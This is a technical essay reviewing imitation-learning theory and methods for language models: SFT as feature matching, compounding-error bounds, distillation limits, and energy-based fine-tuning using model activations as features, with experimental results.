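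Their theorem states that minimizing the next-token loss produces, with probability at least 0.9 and after trying only two model sizes, a model against which no test of limited size and running time has an advantage above ε. The proof turns a successful test into a better model. If a test has advantage α, lowering the probability of the continuations it flags by a factor of exp(−α), and rescaling, reduces the loss per token by at least α²/(4h), where h is the window length in tokens. A somewhat larger network can make this correction. So if moving to the larger network improves the loss per token by less than ε²/(4h), no test within those limits has an advantage above ε. Applying this result doesn't require finding a test, but the threshold is very small. For ε = 0.1 and a window of 100 tokens, it is 0.000025 per token.

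The required model size grows with h and the size of the tests, but not with document length. However, the bound on the model's running time grows faster than exponentially with h, and the theorem covers recurrent networks, not the transformers behind current language models. Cao and Vempala also assume that training finds the lowest loss on the true distribution of text, so their theorem does not give the number of demonstrations needed.

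## Is supervised fine-tuning already feature matching?

Cao and Vempala's theorem gives next-token training a guarantee that usually takes a discriminator. For one particular list of features, next-token training is also equivalent to feature matching. The list has a feature for every pair of a prefix s (the prompt and the text so far) and a possible next token a. The feature is 1 if a response passes through s and continues with a, and 0 otherwise, so its average under a policy is

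μ(s, a) = P(s) · π(a | s)

where P(s) is the probability that the policy reaches the prefix. These averages are the occupancy measure that Ho and Ermon matched, written out for text. A policy that matches all of them reaches each prefix as often as the expert does, so it must also have the expert's next-token probabilities there.

The maximum-entropy solution for these features gives a response the probability

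p(y | x) = exp(w(s₁, a₁) + w(s₂, a₂) + …) / Z(x)

with a free weight for every pair. Every next-token model that gives each token some probability has this form, because we can set w(s, a) = log π(a | s). The sum is then the log-probability of the whole response, and Z(x) is 1. Conversely, every distribution of this form is a product of next-token probabilities, so choosing the weights amounts to choosing a next-token model. In Ziebart and colleagues' method, the right weights are those that make the demonstrations most likely. SFT looks for the next-token probabilities that do the same, so the two problems have the same solution.

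Suppose that three of the support agent's ten recorded answers to a question begin with "Your", and two of those three continue with "parcel". The next-token loss is lowest when the model begins with "Your" 30 percent of the time and follows it with "parcel" two-thirds of the time. Feature matching requires the feature for "Your" to average 0.3 and the feature for "Your parcel" to average 0.2, so "parcel" must again follow "Your" two-thirds of the time (0.2/0.3). Entropy is no longer needed to choose between distributions, because only one distribution over responses has the right averages.

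In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) write the SFT loss as the KL divergence from the recorded answers to the model, plus a constant. If the model can represent the expert, this divergence and every other measure of distance are zero at the expert's policy, so in principle it makes no difference which one a developer minimizes.

Feature matching can therefore give a different result from SFT only if the features, model, data or optimization are limited. The features may not capture all of the expert's behaviour. For example, length and politeness don't capture spelling mistakes. The model may be unable to represent the expert, in which case the two methods can produce different approximations. There may be too few demonstrations, or training may stop before it reaches the best solution. Jelassi and colleagues' activation matching,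 for example, reached a lower next-token loss than SFT, and because SFT minimizes that loss directly, limited data or optimization must explain the difference.

### Errors that grow with length

The classical argument for training on the model's own samples is that mistakes can compound over long sequences. SFT trains a model on prefixes that the expert wrote, but at generation time the model continues its own prefixes. An unusual mistake may put it in a situation that no demonstration covers, where further mistakes are more likely.

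Suppose a model makes a mistake once in a thousand tokens on average, and everything after the first mistake is worthless. In a response of 100 tokens, it loses 4.9 tokens on average. In a response of 200 tokens, it loses 18.8, nearly four times as many, because there are twice as many chances to make a mistake and each mistake spoils about twice as much text on average. If the model recovered immediately after each mistake, it would lose only 0.1 tokens on average in the shorter response and 0.2 in the longer one.

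Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that this can happen to behavioural cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) restates the result: a learner with an error rate of ε per step in the expert's states can have a shortfall as large as R·T·ε, up to a constant, where T is the number of steps and R is the largest possible total reward. With a reward of up to 1 per step, R equals T and the shortfall grows with T². If the whole response earns a single score between 0 and 1, R is 1 and the shortfall grows only with T.

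Swamy and colleagues compared three ways of matching an expert, each a game against an adversary. The adversary compares either rewards or the long-run values of actions, meaning the total reward expected after taking each action. In the table, ε is the mismatch per step that remains after training, and the recovery constant c is roughly the number of steps the expert needs to recover from a mistake.

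| The adversary compares | In which states | The learner needs | Largest shortfall, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | The learner's own and the expert's | Its own samples and recorded demonstrations | εT |
| Long-run values of actions | The expert's | Recorded demonstrations only | εT² |
| Long-run values of actions | The learner's own | Its own samples and an expert to query | εcT |

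Abbeel and Ng's feature matching compares rewards, and behavioural cloning compares actions in the expert's states. DAgger is an example of the third approach. The learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each state the learner reached, and the learner trains on these corrected examples.

Swamy and colleagues use the example of a cliff to show why the first two bounds differ. A learner that falls off loses 1 point for every remaining step, and the expert never falls. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the learner falls at the first step with probability 0.1. In the expert's states, the learner goes wrong only at that step, so its average error is 0.1/100, or 0.001 per step. But it loses about 10 points per episode on average. Comparing rewards on the learner's own samples would include the time spent at the bottom of the cliff, so the mismatch would be about 0.1 per step. To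 reduce that mismatch to 0.001, the learner would have to fall only once in a thousand episodes.

The same mismatch is therefore much harder to reach on the learner's own samples. The search is also harder, because early choices affect everything that follows. Matching rewards means searching among all 10⁷⁵² possible responses of 160 tokens, whereas matching the expert in the expert's own states takes 160 separate choices among 50,000 tokens along each demonstration, or 8 million options in total. In problems where nobody can recover from a mistake, even matching rewards may require an error rate that shrinks in proportion to 1/T. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments on two simulated robots, behavioural cloning also reached the expert's performance with enough data, although on one robot a reward-matching method needed far fewer demonstrations.

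### How log loss avoids the growth

These bounds start from a given error rate, without saying how many demonstrations it takes to reach it. Foster and colleagues answer that question for log loss, the loss that SFT uses. They treat SFT as maximum-likelihood estimation for whole responses. Suppose the model can represent |Π| different policies and the expert's is one of them. After training on n demonstrations, with probability at least 1 − δ,

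Σ (√π̂(y) − √π_E(y))² ≤ 2·log(|Π|/δ)/n

The left side is the squared Hellinger distance between the learned policy π̂ and the expert's, averaged over prompts. The length of the responses doesn't appear. For an expert who always gives the same answer to the same prompt, Foster and colleagues prove that the shortfall is at most 4R times this distance, and that

V(π_E) − V(π̂) ≤ 8R·log(2|Π|/δ)/n

When each response gets a single score between 0 and 1, the bound doesn't depend on the response length T. When every token gets a reward, the bound grows in proportion to T instead of T².

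The proof uses the probability that the learner and the expert disagree anywhere in a response. They write the same text until they first disagree, so this probability is the same whether we follow the learner's text or the expert's. The shortfall is at most R times this probability, however badly the learner behaves after the first disagreement.

The older analysis combined two worst cases that cannot occur together. Its bound on the error rate per token is tight when a few responses are wrong throughout, but then each of those responses loses its reward only once. Its bound on the damage per mistake is tight when mistakes are spread out, one to a response. But then a learner with a high error rate per token would fail on a large share of responses, and n demonstrations are enough to rule that out.

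With a million candidate policies and 95 percent confidence, a shortfall of at most 0.1 takes about 1,400 demonstrations, whether the responses have ten tokens or ten thousand. The formula is useful for showing how the requirement changes with length, but useless as a practical estimate for a large network. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters has so many possible settings that the formula gives nearly 900 billion demonstrations. The lack of dependence on length also relies on the model using the same parameters at every position, as transformers do. If each position had its own parameters, log|Π| would grow with T.

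When the expert is a language model that samples its answers, the same prompt can lead to different responses, so the error shrinks only as 1/√n. Halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. With one score per response, the number of demonstrations needed still doesn't depend on length. If every token gets a reward, that number can again grow with T², but Foster and colleagues prove that no method avoids this in the worst case, even if it can query the expert during training.

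Feature matching without expert queries differs slightly because it uses known transitions or a simulator. Foster and colleagues expect this to reduce the number of demonstrations needed in some problems but not others. In one known example, with few states and a separate rule for each step, knowing the transitions reduces the growth in that number from T² to T^1.5.

Foster and colleagues tested imitation on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, varying the length of an episode from 50 to 500 steps and scaling the rewards to keep the expert's total at 1. As episodes got longer, the imitator's shortfall stayed about the same for the robot and fell slightly for the game. For a language task, they trained a small transformer to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, then trained a second one of the same design to imitate it. For a fixed number of demonstrations, however, this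 imitator did worse on longer sequences.

Foster and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task, because a longer sequence needs a more complicated policy. The size of the expert's weights, a rough measure of complexity, grew with length. This result fits the theory but also limits what we can expect from it for text. Long answers are often harder to write, and learning to write them can take more demonstrations even if mistakes don't compound.

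### When the student can't represent the expert

If even the best policy the model can represent has an error rate of ε per token, the possible shortfall is again R·T·ε, and more demonstrations don't reduce it. The obvious example is a small model learning from a much larger one.

Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) compared the two situations in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* They used Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target; GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems; and DeepScaleR, a set of harder maths problems. For each, they trained a model of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters with verifiable rewards and used it as the expert. The student and the expert started from the same model, so the student was able to represent the expert's policy.

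SFT on the expert's answers raised the student to the expert's accuracy in all three cases. On-policy distillation, in which the student writes answers and the expert supplies its probabilities for them, was no more accurate than SFT and no faster. The DeepScaleR responses could run to 8,192 tokens during the expert's training, so if mistakes compounded badly with length, SFT should have done poorly there.

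SFT did much worse with experts that the student presumably couldn't represent. Zhang and colleagues trained the student on ground-truth solutions for Countdown, and on answers from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a far larger model with over 95 percent accuracy, for GSM8K. In both cases the student scored well below its expert. The GSM8K training also lowered the student's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by more than 2 points, compared with at most 0.5 points when it learned from the expert it could represent.

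This comparison varies more than whether the student can represent the expert. An expert made from the student's own starting model also writes in a similar style, so its answers are easier to learn. The experiment doesn't test on-policy distillation from the ground-truth solutions or from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Zhang and colleagues rely on other researchers' work for evidence that distillation beats SFT when the expert is much stronger.

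A student can also differ from its expert in ways that hardly affect the reward. Zhang and colleagues compared 840 answers from DeepSeek-R1-0528 with 840 from an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from it, all to problems from the AIME, a maths competition. The share of answers containing the word "wait" differed by 29 percentage points, and the distributions of answer length differed by 30 points in total variation. Accuracy differed by only 5.5 points.

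This matters because much of the theory measures success by how close the student comes to the expert's whole distribution. According to Zhang and colleagues, Rohatgi and colleagues proved in 2025 that one offline algorithm gets close in Hellinger distance with the fewest possible demonstrations, even when the student can't represent the expert. Interacting with the expert therefore adds little toward that goal, but it could still help a student choose which differences from the expert to accept.

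Zhang and colleagues illustrate that choice with a toy example. Each answer is a point with two coordinates, which we can call style and quality, and an answer is good if its quality is above 0. Answers follow a bell curve around their average, with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate. The expert averages −2 on style and 2 on quality, so 97.7 percent of its answers are good. One student's average style is fixed at 0, but its average quality can vary. The closest it can get to the expert is (0, 2), where its answers are as good as the expert's. Another student's average style and quality must be equal. The closest it can get is (0, 0), where only half of its answers are good.

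SFT would choose the same points, because KL divergence is symmetric between bell curves of equal spread. If a developer matches only average quality, the second student moves to (2, 2), which is much further from the expert overall, but 97.7 percent of its answers are good. This is the clearest advantage of a short feature list over SFT, because a limited model can match the listed features at the expense of the others. But if the developer matches only style, the second student moves to (−2, −2), where only 2.3 percent of its answers are good.

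### What demonstrations can't reveal

Even a student that could perform as well as its expert may not learn how from demonstrations. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common kinds of maths problem. On 99 percent of the problems of each kind, the expert uses an elegant method that is too hard for the student. On the other 1 percent, it uses a plodding method that the student can manage. The student knows two plodding methods for each kind, and only one of them works.

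The elegant solutions don't reveal which plodding method works. After 100,000 demonstrations, the student would still have seen no usable example for about 37 percent of the kinds. It would have to guess on those, and about 18 percent of all its answers would be wrong. Zhang and colleagues prove a general result of this type. For any method that learns only from N independent demonstrations, there are problems where the shortfall is at least of the order of

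C·log|Π| / N, or 1 if that is smaller

where C is the largest ratio between the best student's probability for an answer and the expert's. In the example, C is 100. It is 1 if the student can represent the expert. Each response counts as a single action in this theorem, so the difficulty has nothing to do with length.

On-policy distillation avoids the problem by having the expert score the student's own attempts. The expert gives a probability of 1 percent to the method that works and zero to the other one, so one query is enough to identify the working method for each kind of problem. But this requires an expert that can report probabilities. A human support agent can't, and recorded answers don't contain them.

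Feature matching on the student's own samples collects no new data from the expert, so sampling alone can't overcome this limit. The extra information has to come from the features. If one of them measures correctness, the expert's average on it is 1, and the student can match that only by finding the method that works. If the features measure only length and politeness, the student still has to guess which method works.

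An expert's probabilities can mislead a student too, because they reflect more than quality. Zhang and colleagues split the expert's score for a response, such as its log-probability, into three parts:

score(x, y) = α·r(x, y) + h(x, y) + b(x)

Here r is the true reward, α is the strength of its influence on the score, h contains the expert's other preferences, and b depends only on the prompt. Suppose that training gets within ε of the best possible average score, and that no policy this close to the best can gain more than δ over a good reference student through h. The learned policy's reward is then at most (ε + δ)/α below the reference student's. The bound is useful if the expert's other preferences are weak or the student can't act on them. For example, an expert's preference for short solutions does no harm if every student capable of solving the problems needs long ones.

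To test this condition, Zhang and colleagues distilled two 7-billion-parameter experts into the same student, which initially had 25.0 percent accuracy on AIME problems. One expert raised it to 32.8 percent and the other to 27.1 percent, and the estimated bound was smaller for the better teacher. With only two experts, this is weak evidence. Calculating the bound also requires the true reward, so a developer who doesn't know the reward can't use it to choose a teacher.

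### Learning less than the whole policy

*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* uses inverse reinforcement learning, without expert queries, to pick the policy whose states and actions look most like the expert's under a worst-case test. The policy's shortfall relative to the expert is at most 3/(1 − γ) times the remaining difference, plus a sampling error that shrinks with more data. Since 1/(1 − γ) is the effective length of an episode, the loss from a limited model grows in proportion to that length, not its square. The algorithm needs known transitions, which text has, but it also compares every pair of candidate policies, which is impossible for a language model.

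A faster method starts the learner from states in the expert's demonstrations, so that it doesn't have to find them. For text, this would mean giving the model the first half of a reference solution and training it to finish. A limited learner may gain little from this. A robot that can complete a backflip from the halfway point may never get there, and a small model may never write the first half of an expert's proof. The proposed remedy is to add starting points that a good but limited policy would reach. Adding such starting points from other data improved the results in the experiments, which were all on control tasks.

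A learner that can query the expert may not need to represent the expert's policy. Foster and colleagues give a two-step example in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern. A learner that has only recordings must imitate that pattern, while one that can query the expert can take a simpler first action and learn how to correct for it at the second step.

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) develop this idea in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* Their algorithm needs a model that can represent the expert's value function, which is the total reward expected after each action if the expert takes over from there. The value function can be much simpler than the expert's policy. If a hundred phrasings of an answer are equally good, the value function gives them all the same number, but the policy has to specify how often the expert uses each. When a whole response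 counts as one action, the value function is just the reward, so the condition resembles Abbeel and Ng's assumption about the reward.

Viano and colleagues also prove that recorded demonstrations alone can't provide this advantage in general. Without stronger assumptions, the number of demonstrations must grow with the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy. In simulated control tasks, they gave the algorithm ten rounds of expert queries and compared it with behavioural cloning, DAgger and an offline value-based method. The algorithm did best, especially when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. Its guarantee is weaker for long responses, because the bound on the number of queries grows with at least the fifth power of their length.

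### The same target with different noise

Methods with the same target can still differ in how easily training reaches it. Huang and colleagues compare SFT on a teacher's answers with on-policy distillation, which weights each sampled response by the difference between the teacher's log-probability and the student's. Once the two models match, every weight is zero and the student stops changing. SFT's updates average to zero at that point, but each batch still moves the student a little because it contains only a sample of the possible answers. When the models are far apart, distillation can be much noisier than SFT, since the student may generate answers that the teacher gives almost zero probability, and these get very large weights.

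The squared-distance reward for feature matching is bounded if the features are, and near a match it is small, apart from sampling error in the averages. However, it can reinforce only answers the model already writes. If the support agent's kind of answer appears once in a million samples, training on the model's own samples will almost never find it. SFT directly raises the probability of the agent's answers, however unlikely they were initially, so a developer can use SFT first and match features afterwards.

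## Can a language model's own activations serve as the features?

Matching features lets a developer choose which parts of an expert's behaviour to copy, but someone has to list the features. A language model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model reads an answer, could replace that list. Probes can use these numbers to detect harmfulness or false claims. In energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT), Jelassi and colleagues train a model until the activations have the same averages for its own text as for the demonstrations.

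### From a loss to a reward

EBFT matches averages for every prompt separately. If μ_π(x) and μ_E(x) are the average features of the model and the expert on prompt x, the loss is

L(π) = E‖μ_π(x) − μ_E(x)‖²

If the developer has only one recorded answer y* per prompt, they measure E‖μ_π(x) − φ(x, y*)‖² instead of L(π). The recorded answer's features equal the expert's average features in expectation, so the cross term in the expanded square is zero, and the measured loss is L(π) plus the variance of the expert's features. Training can't change that variance, so minimizing the measured loss also minimizes L(π).

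To get a reward for each response, suppose training makes a response y slightly more likely. The model's average then moves slightly toward φ(x, y). Up to a constant that is the same for every response, the measured loss falls at the rate

r(y) = 2φ(x, y)·φ(x, y*) − 2φ(x, y)·μ_π(x)

The first term is the response's similarity to the demonstration, and the second is its similarity to what the model usually writes. This is twice the squared-distance reward from the support example, with a single demonstration in place of the expert's average. The model's own average is also unknown, so EBFT estimates it from the other samples for the same prompt. With n samples, sample j earns

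r_j = 2φ_j·φ* − (2/(n − 1)) · (sum of φ_j·φ_i over the other samples i)

Suppose the demonstration has features (1, 0) and the model writes three samples with features (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first sample gets 2 for matching the demonstration and loses 1 for matching the second sample, so its reward is 1. The second sample's reward is also 1, and the third's is 0. If all three samples are (1, 0), each gets 2 − 2 = 0, and the rewards don't change the model further. If only one sample is (1, 0), its reward is 2, and the other two get −1 each for matching each other. The reward for writing the matching answer is therefore highest when the model rarely writes it.

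The second term also keeps the model from settling on one answer. Suppose the expert gives answer A, with features (1, 0), 60 percent of the time and answer B, with features (0, 1), 40 percent of the time. With the first term alone, the average reward would be 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B, no matter how often the model gave each answer, so training would push the model to always give A. With both terms, the average rewards are equal only when the model gives A 60 percent of the time.

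### The feature network and whitening

The features come from a frozen copy of the model as it was before training. EBFT takes the activations at the last token from layers a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the network, scales each layer's activations to length 1, and joins them into one list. Jelassi and colleagues chose these depths because the middle layers carry more of the meaning and structure, while early layers capture low-level information and the final layers specialize in predicting the next token.

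Raw activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the directions with the most variation can dominate the loss. Whitening rescales the features to correct for this. If Σ is the average of φφᵀ over the model's own responses, the whitened gap is

(μ_E − μ_π)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ_E − μ_π)

If every possible response had its own feature, equal to 1 for that response and 0 otherwise, the whitened gap would equal the χ² divergence, which is the sum of (π_E(y | x) − π(y | x))²/π(y | x) over all responses. With fewer features, the gap is a lower bound on the χ² divergence. When the two distributions are close, half the χ² divergence approximates the KL divergence that SFT minimizes. For example, if the expert gives A 60 percent of the time and the model gives it 50 percent of the time, half the χ² divergence is 0.0200 and the KL divergence is 0.0201.

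The practical version is further from this theory because it has to estimate Σ, a matrix with thousands of rows, from four samples. Jelassi and colleagues prove that whitening then makes the features of any two different samples perpendicular. The second term of the reward therefore penalizes only exact repeats, and two paraphrases of a sentence count as no more alike than two unrelated sentences.

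The estimate also shrinks the demonstration's whitened features, which weakens the first term. To correct this, Jelassi and colleagues replace the dot product in that term with the cosine of the angle between the sample and the demonstration. But if all four samples differ, the squares of their cosines add up to 1 however close the samples are to the demonstration. The reward then ranks the samples against one another, and its effect on the model won't necessarily weaken as the model approaches the expert. Jelassi and colleagues acknowledge that the whitened version doesn't explicitly minimize any particular loss. So the argument that the expert's own distribution has the lowest loss applies to the basic version, not to the whitened version they used in their main experiments.

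### Eight tokens at a time

Sampling whole answers is slow, so EBFT samples short continuations. It takes a training text of up to 1,024 tokens and picks a starting point every 8 tokens, which gives up to 127 prefixes. The model writes four 8-token continuations from each prefix. An attention mask prevents the continuations from attending to one another, so the model can generate them all in parallel. For translation, the continuations are 4 tokens long and start every 2 tokens.

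This training is on-policy only within each short window. The prefix always comes from the demonstration, so the model never has to recover from a mistake it made a hundred tokens earlier. Still, EBFT had a lower measured loss than SFT or RLVR at every completion length tested, including lengths well beyond 8 tokens.

*Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, an article by Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) explaining the method, says SFT's loss grows with length because the model is miscalibrated, though the expert's variance could explain some of the growth.

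The name of the method comes from a variant with a KL penalty. Minimizing ‖μ_π(x) − μ_E(x)‖² + β·KL(π ‖ π₀) for each prompt gives

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(w·φ(x, y)), with w = 2(μ_E(x) − μ_π(x))/β

This has the same exponential form as the maximum-entropy solution, and physicists would call −w·φ an energy. The weights are proportional to the remaining gap, so the match can't be exact unless the reference model already matches. Suppose the only feature is whether an answer apologizes, the expert always apologizes, and the reference model does so half the time. The trained model then apologizes 66 percent of the time with β = 1 and 89 percent with β = 0.1. Jelassi and colleagues left out the KL penalty in their experiments, but they did test adding SFT's next-token loss with a weight of up to 0.1.

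### What EBFT achieved

Jelassi and colleagues ran experiments on three tasks. For question-and-answer coding, they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 100,000 programming questions with reference solutions. For unstructured coding, they trained the same model on 40,000 files of plain Python, where RLVR is impossible because there is nothing to check. For translation, they trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on 100,000 sentence pairs. The RLVR reward was based on unit tests for question-and-answer coding and on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference translation, for translation. Accuracy in the table is the average over several coding benchmarks when the model always picks its most likely next token. COMET is an automatic score of translation quality. Cross-entropy is the next-token loss on held-out demonstrations.

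| Task and measure | Base model | SFT | RLVR | EBFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q&A coding: accuracy | 0.484 | 0.483 | 0.535 | 0.548 |
| Q&A coding: cross-entropy | 0.338 | 0.289 | 0.774 | 0.207 |
| Q&A coding: feature-matching loss | 0.361 | 0.315 | 0.442 | 0.258 |
| Unstructured coding: accuracy | 0.473 | 0.504 | – | 0.548 |
| Unstructured coding: cross-entropy | 0.631 | 0.501 | – | 0.499 |
| Unstructured coding: feature-matching loss | 0.369 | 0.321 | – | 0.320 |
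| Translation: COMET | 0.644 | 0.717 | 0.697 | 0.725 |
| Translation: cross-entropy | 1.870 | 1.782 | 2.454 | 1.670 |
| Translation: feature-matching loss | 0.637 | 0.690 | 0.641 | 0.578 |

EBFT was more accurate than SFT on both coding tasks and about as accurate as RLVR, without using unit tests. RLVR did better when it started from a model already trained with one epoch of SFT, with an accuracy of 0.529 on single randomly sampled answers, compared with 0.510 for EBFT. RLVR's high cross-entropy on code is not necessarily a defect, because a model that writes correct programs in its own style also gives low probability to the reference solutions.

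Some of these differences are small. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, the best EBFT run solved 81, the best SFT run 75 and the best RLVR run 74. Jelassi and colleagues report the best results for each method but tried nine settings for EBFT, four for SFT and two for RLVR, so EBFT had more chances of a lucky score. EBFT also took about 36 hours to train for one epoch on question-and-answer coding, compared with half an hour for SFT, though Jelassi and colleagues say their code could be faster.

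EBFT also did better than SFT on programming languages absent from the training data. After training on Python questions, the EBFT model solved 52.4 percent of problems in eight other languages, compared with 50.6 percent for the base model and 46.5 percent for the SFT model. On noisy Reddit comments, EBFT's translations had a COMET score of 0.737, compared with 0.703 for SFT and 0.705 for RLVR. On cleaner text from a standard translation benchmark, SFT scored slightly higher, at 0.747 to EBFT's 0.740.

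On question-and-answer coding, EBFT had a lower cross-entropy than SFT (about 0.25 compared with 0.289), even without the added next-token loss. Jelassi and colleagues attribute this to the link between whitening and the χ² divergence. That link may explain why matching features lowers cross-entropy, but not why it does so better than SFT, which minimizes cross-entropy directly.

The feature-matching loss is a poor guide to accuracy in these results. On unstructured coding, EBFT and SFT had almost the same loss, 0.320 and 0.321, but EBFT was 4.4 percentage points more accurate. In translation, SFT raised the COMET score from 0.644 to 0.717 while its feature-matching loss got worse. RLVR got good results on code with the highest loss. These results don't contradict Abbeel and Ng, who guarantee only that a close match is sufficient for good performance. Each measured loss includes the expert's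 variance, so the size of the real gap is unknown. EBFT's accuracy gains may come from something other than a closer match.

### Do the features carry meaning?

Jelassi and colleagues say that the first term of the reward pushes the model toward "semantically faithful outputs". Microsoft's *New fine-tuning of language models*, a talk about EBFT, is subtitled "Match meaning, not tokens". The paper's examples give mixed support to this claim. The EBFT model correctly counted overlapping occurrences of a string, while the SFT and RLVR models skipped the overlaps. But one French translation that the paper presents as clean turns "What a way for spring training to end" into a sentence beginning "Quel bonheur" ("What happiness").

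The ablations are more informative. Jelassi and colleagues changed one part of the feature network at a time and trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model again on coding questions:

- Removing whitening, or averaging the activations over all tokens instead of using the last one, did the most damage.
- Giving the feature network random weights hurt only modestly.
- Replacing it with a model of 7 billion parameters made little difference.

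A network with random weights has learned nothing about language, but its activations still depend on a text's tokens and their order, so continuations that share most of their tokens will tend to have similar features. With these features, the reward probably measures something close to token overlap with the demonstration. If EBFT keeps most of its benefit when the features come from a random network, most of that benefit doesn't depend on learned meaning. The whitening result fits this explanation, because with four samples the second term detects only exact repeats, whatever the network has learned.

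The obvious control would be to measure similarity by counting shared tokens and leave the rest of EBFT unchanged, but Jelassi and colleagues don't report this test. Their translation experiment comes closest, because it compares EBFT with RLVR that used word overlap as the reward. EBFT scored higher, 0.725 to 0.697, or 0.734 to 0.724 when both started from an SFT model. However, the two methods also used samples of different lengths, and RLVR had no term that discouraged repetition.

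A second control would be to train with a reward that contains no information. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) studies this kind of training, which follows the usual reinforcement learning procedure except that the reward doesn't indicate whether a response is correct. Without such a run, we can't rule out that some of EBFT's improvement comes from training on the model's own samples under almost any reward.

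Learned features do help in a related setting. *ExTra* (2026) trains models with a reward for correct answers plus a bonus for solutions that differ from earlier ones. Measuring novelty with learned embeddings instead of sequences of four tokens raised accuracy by 1 percentage point for single attempts, and by 5 points when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts was correct. The embeddings were better at recognizing when two solutions used different words for the same idea, an ability that whitening removes from EBFT's second term.

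But even a learned measure of similarity can be a poor target. *DP-RFT* (2026) trains models to generate synthetic text that resembles a private collection without copying it. When the reward was embedding similarity alone, the text became more similar to the private medical abstracts but less useful for its intended purpose. DP-RFT usually adds a second reward to prevent this. The experiment maximized similarity instead of matching an average, so it resembles EBFT without its second term.

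### Do matching averages force matching distributions?

Jelassi and colleagues write that the loss "cannot be fooled" if the features are rich enough that only the expert's distribution has the expert's feature averages. They hypothesize that the activations they use come close to this. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 4 × 10³⁷ continuations of 8 tokens, and the 4,608 features of the 1.5-billion-parameter model are far too few to single out one distribution over them. The hypothesis therefore can't be true of all distributions, but it could still be approximately true of those that a language model reaches in practice.

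Even if a network is injective, meaning that it gives every text different features, two different distributions over texts can have the same average features. Suppose four answers have features (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). An expert who gives the first two equally often and a model that gives the last two equally often both average (0.5, 0.5), yet they never give the same answer.

One of the EBFT experiments shows how loosely the averages constrain the model. When Jelassi and colleagues halved the second term of the reward and left out the next-token loss, the feature-matching loss fell faster than usual, but cross-entropy rose. This can happen if the model stops giving some rare answers. If it drops an answer that the expert gives one time in a hundred, the averages barely change, but the cross-entropy becomes very large because the model gives almost no probability to text that the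 expert sometimes writes. A support assistant could likewise lose the agent's answers to unusual problems and still nearly match the agent's averages.

### Kernels and diffusion language models

In *Representation-Space MMD for Diffusion Language Models*, Drobyshevskiy, Sudakov and colleagues (2026) point out that EBFT's basic loss is a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with a linear kernel, which detects only differences in means. They use a Gaussian kernel instead, so the MMD is zero only if the two feature distributions are identical.

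MMD training has been applied to diffusion language models, which start from masked or noisy text and refine many positions at once. Predicting several words in one step is fast but can produce bad combinations. Suppose two blanks should contain either "New York" or "Los Angeles", with equal probability. If the model fills each blank independently, half of its answers will be "New Angeles" or "Los York". More refinement steps reduce such errors but take longer. MMD training scores whole sampled sequences, so it can penalize these combinations and let the model use fewer steps.

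The loss has the same two parts as EBFT's reward: similarity to the reference text and similarity among the model's own samples. Apart from the kernel, the main change is that the method keeps a separate feature vector for each token, so each sequence provides many points to compare. A frozen diffusion model supplies the features. Training uses policy gradients, as in EBFT, for diffusion models that work with discrete tokens, but the gradient can pass directly through the generated text for those that work with continuous vectors.

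The table shows results for two 16-billion-parameter models, one for maths and one for code. Speed is the average number of tokens the model produces each time it runs.

| Benchmark | Accuracy before → after | Speed before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 92.1% → 92.1% | 5.48 → 6.15 |
| MATH500 (maths) | 75.4% → 76.0% | 5.94 → 6.84 |
| HumanEval-Instruct (code) | 83.5% → 85.9% | 7.36 → 8.07 |
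| MBPP-Instruct (code) | 79.2% → 83.0% | 5.86 → 6.10 |

Training on eight graphics processors took 13 minutes for the maths model and 19 for the code model. The demonstrations came from a related diffusion model that was about as accurate but two to three times slower by this measure, so these results are evidence of faster generation more than of learning from a better expert.

Drobyshevskiy and colleagues also compared versions of the loss on smaller models. On GSM8K, the Gaussian kernel on separate tokens gave the best trade-off between accuracy and number of steps, ahead of the linear kernel, which matches only means. The advantage was larger for discrete models than for continuous ones. For discrete models on ordinary web text, a Gaussian kernel on one averaged vector per sequence ranked second and the linear kernel third. Removing the term that penalizes similarity among the model's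 own samples lowered accuracy in discrete models and made continuous models quickly collapse.

In their comparison of feature networks on GSM8K, activations from the diffusion model worked better than activations from a conventional language model trained on the same data. They also worked better than plain token embeddings, which depend only on the token itself, not its context. This suggests that context in the features helps, at least for diffusion models. But a network with random weights also mixes in context, so the result doesn't show that the features have to be learned.

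Even with the Gaussian kernel, a match doesn't guarantee that two distributions over sequences are equal. The kernel identifies the distribution of token features, but different distributions over whole sequences could produce the same distribution of token features. Drobyshevskiy and colleagues say that existing theory motivates their choice but doesn't prove that a match determines the distribution over sequences.

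### Larger models, longer answers and safety

Jelassi and colleagues tested models of up to 7 billion parameters. Accuracy on HumanEval rose from 0.35 to about 0.49 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 0.37 to 0.60 for the 3-billion model, and from 0.55 to 0.69 for the 7-billion model, so the gains persisted across these sizes. Continuations of 8 tokens are a more serious limit for an assistant, because many properties of a good answer, such as whether it solves the customer's problem, appear only at the end.

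Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) object in *Right in the Right Way* that EBFT reduces the task to matching a fixed set of feature statistics. They prefer a discriminator that keeps learning during training because it can detect differences nobody specified in advance. Their experiments don't include EBFT, so they don't show which approach works better.

The EBFT experiments measured performance on coding and translation, along with the two losses. They did not test whether the trained models gave harmful or dishonest answers, or whether matching the activations of safe demonstrations makes a model safer.

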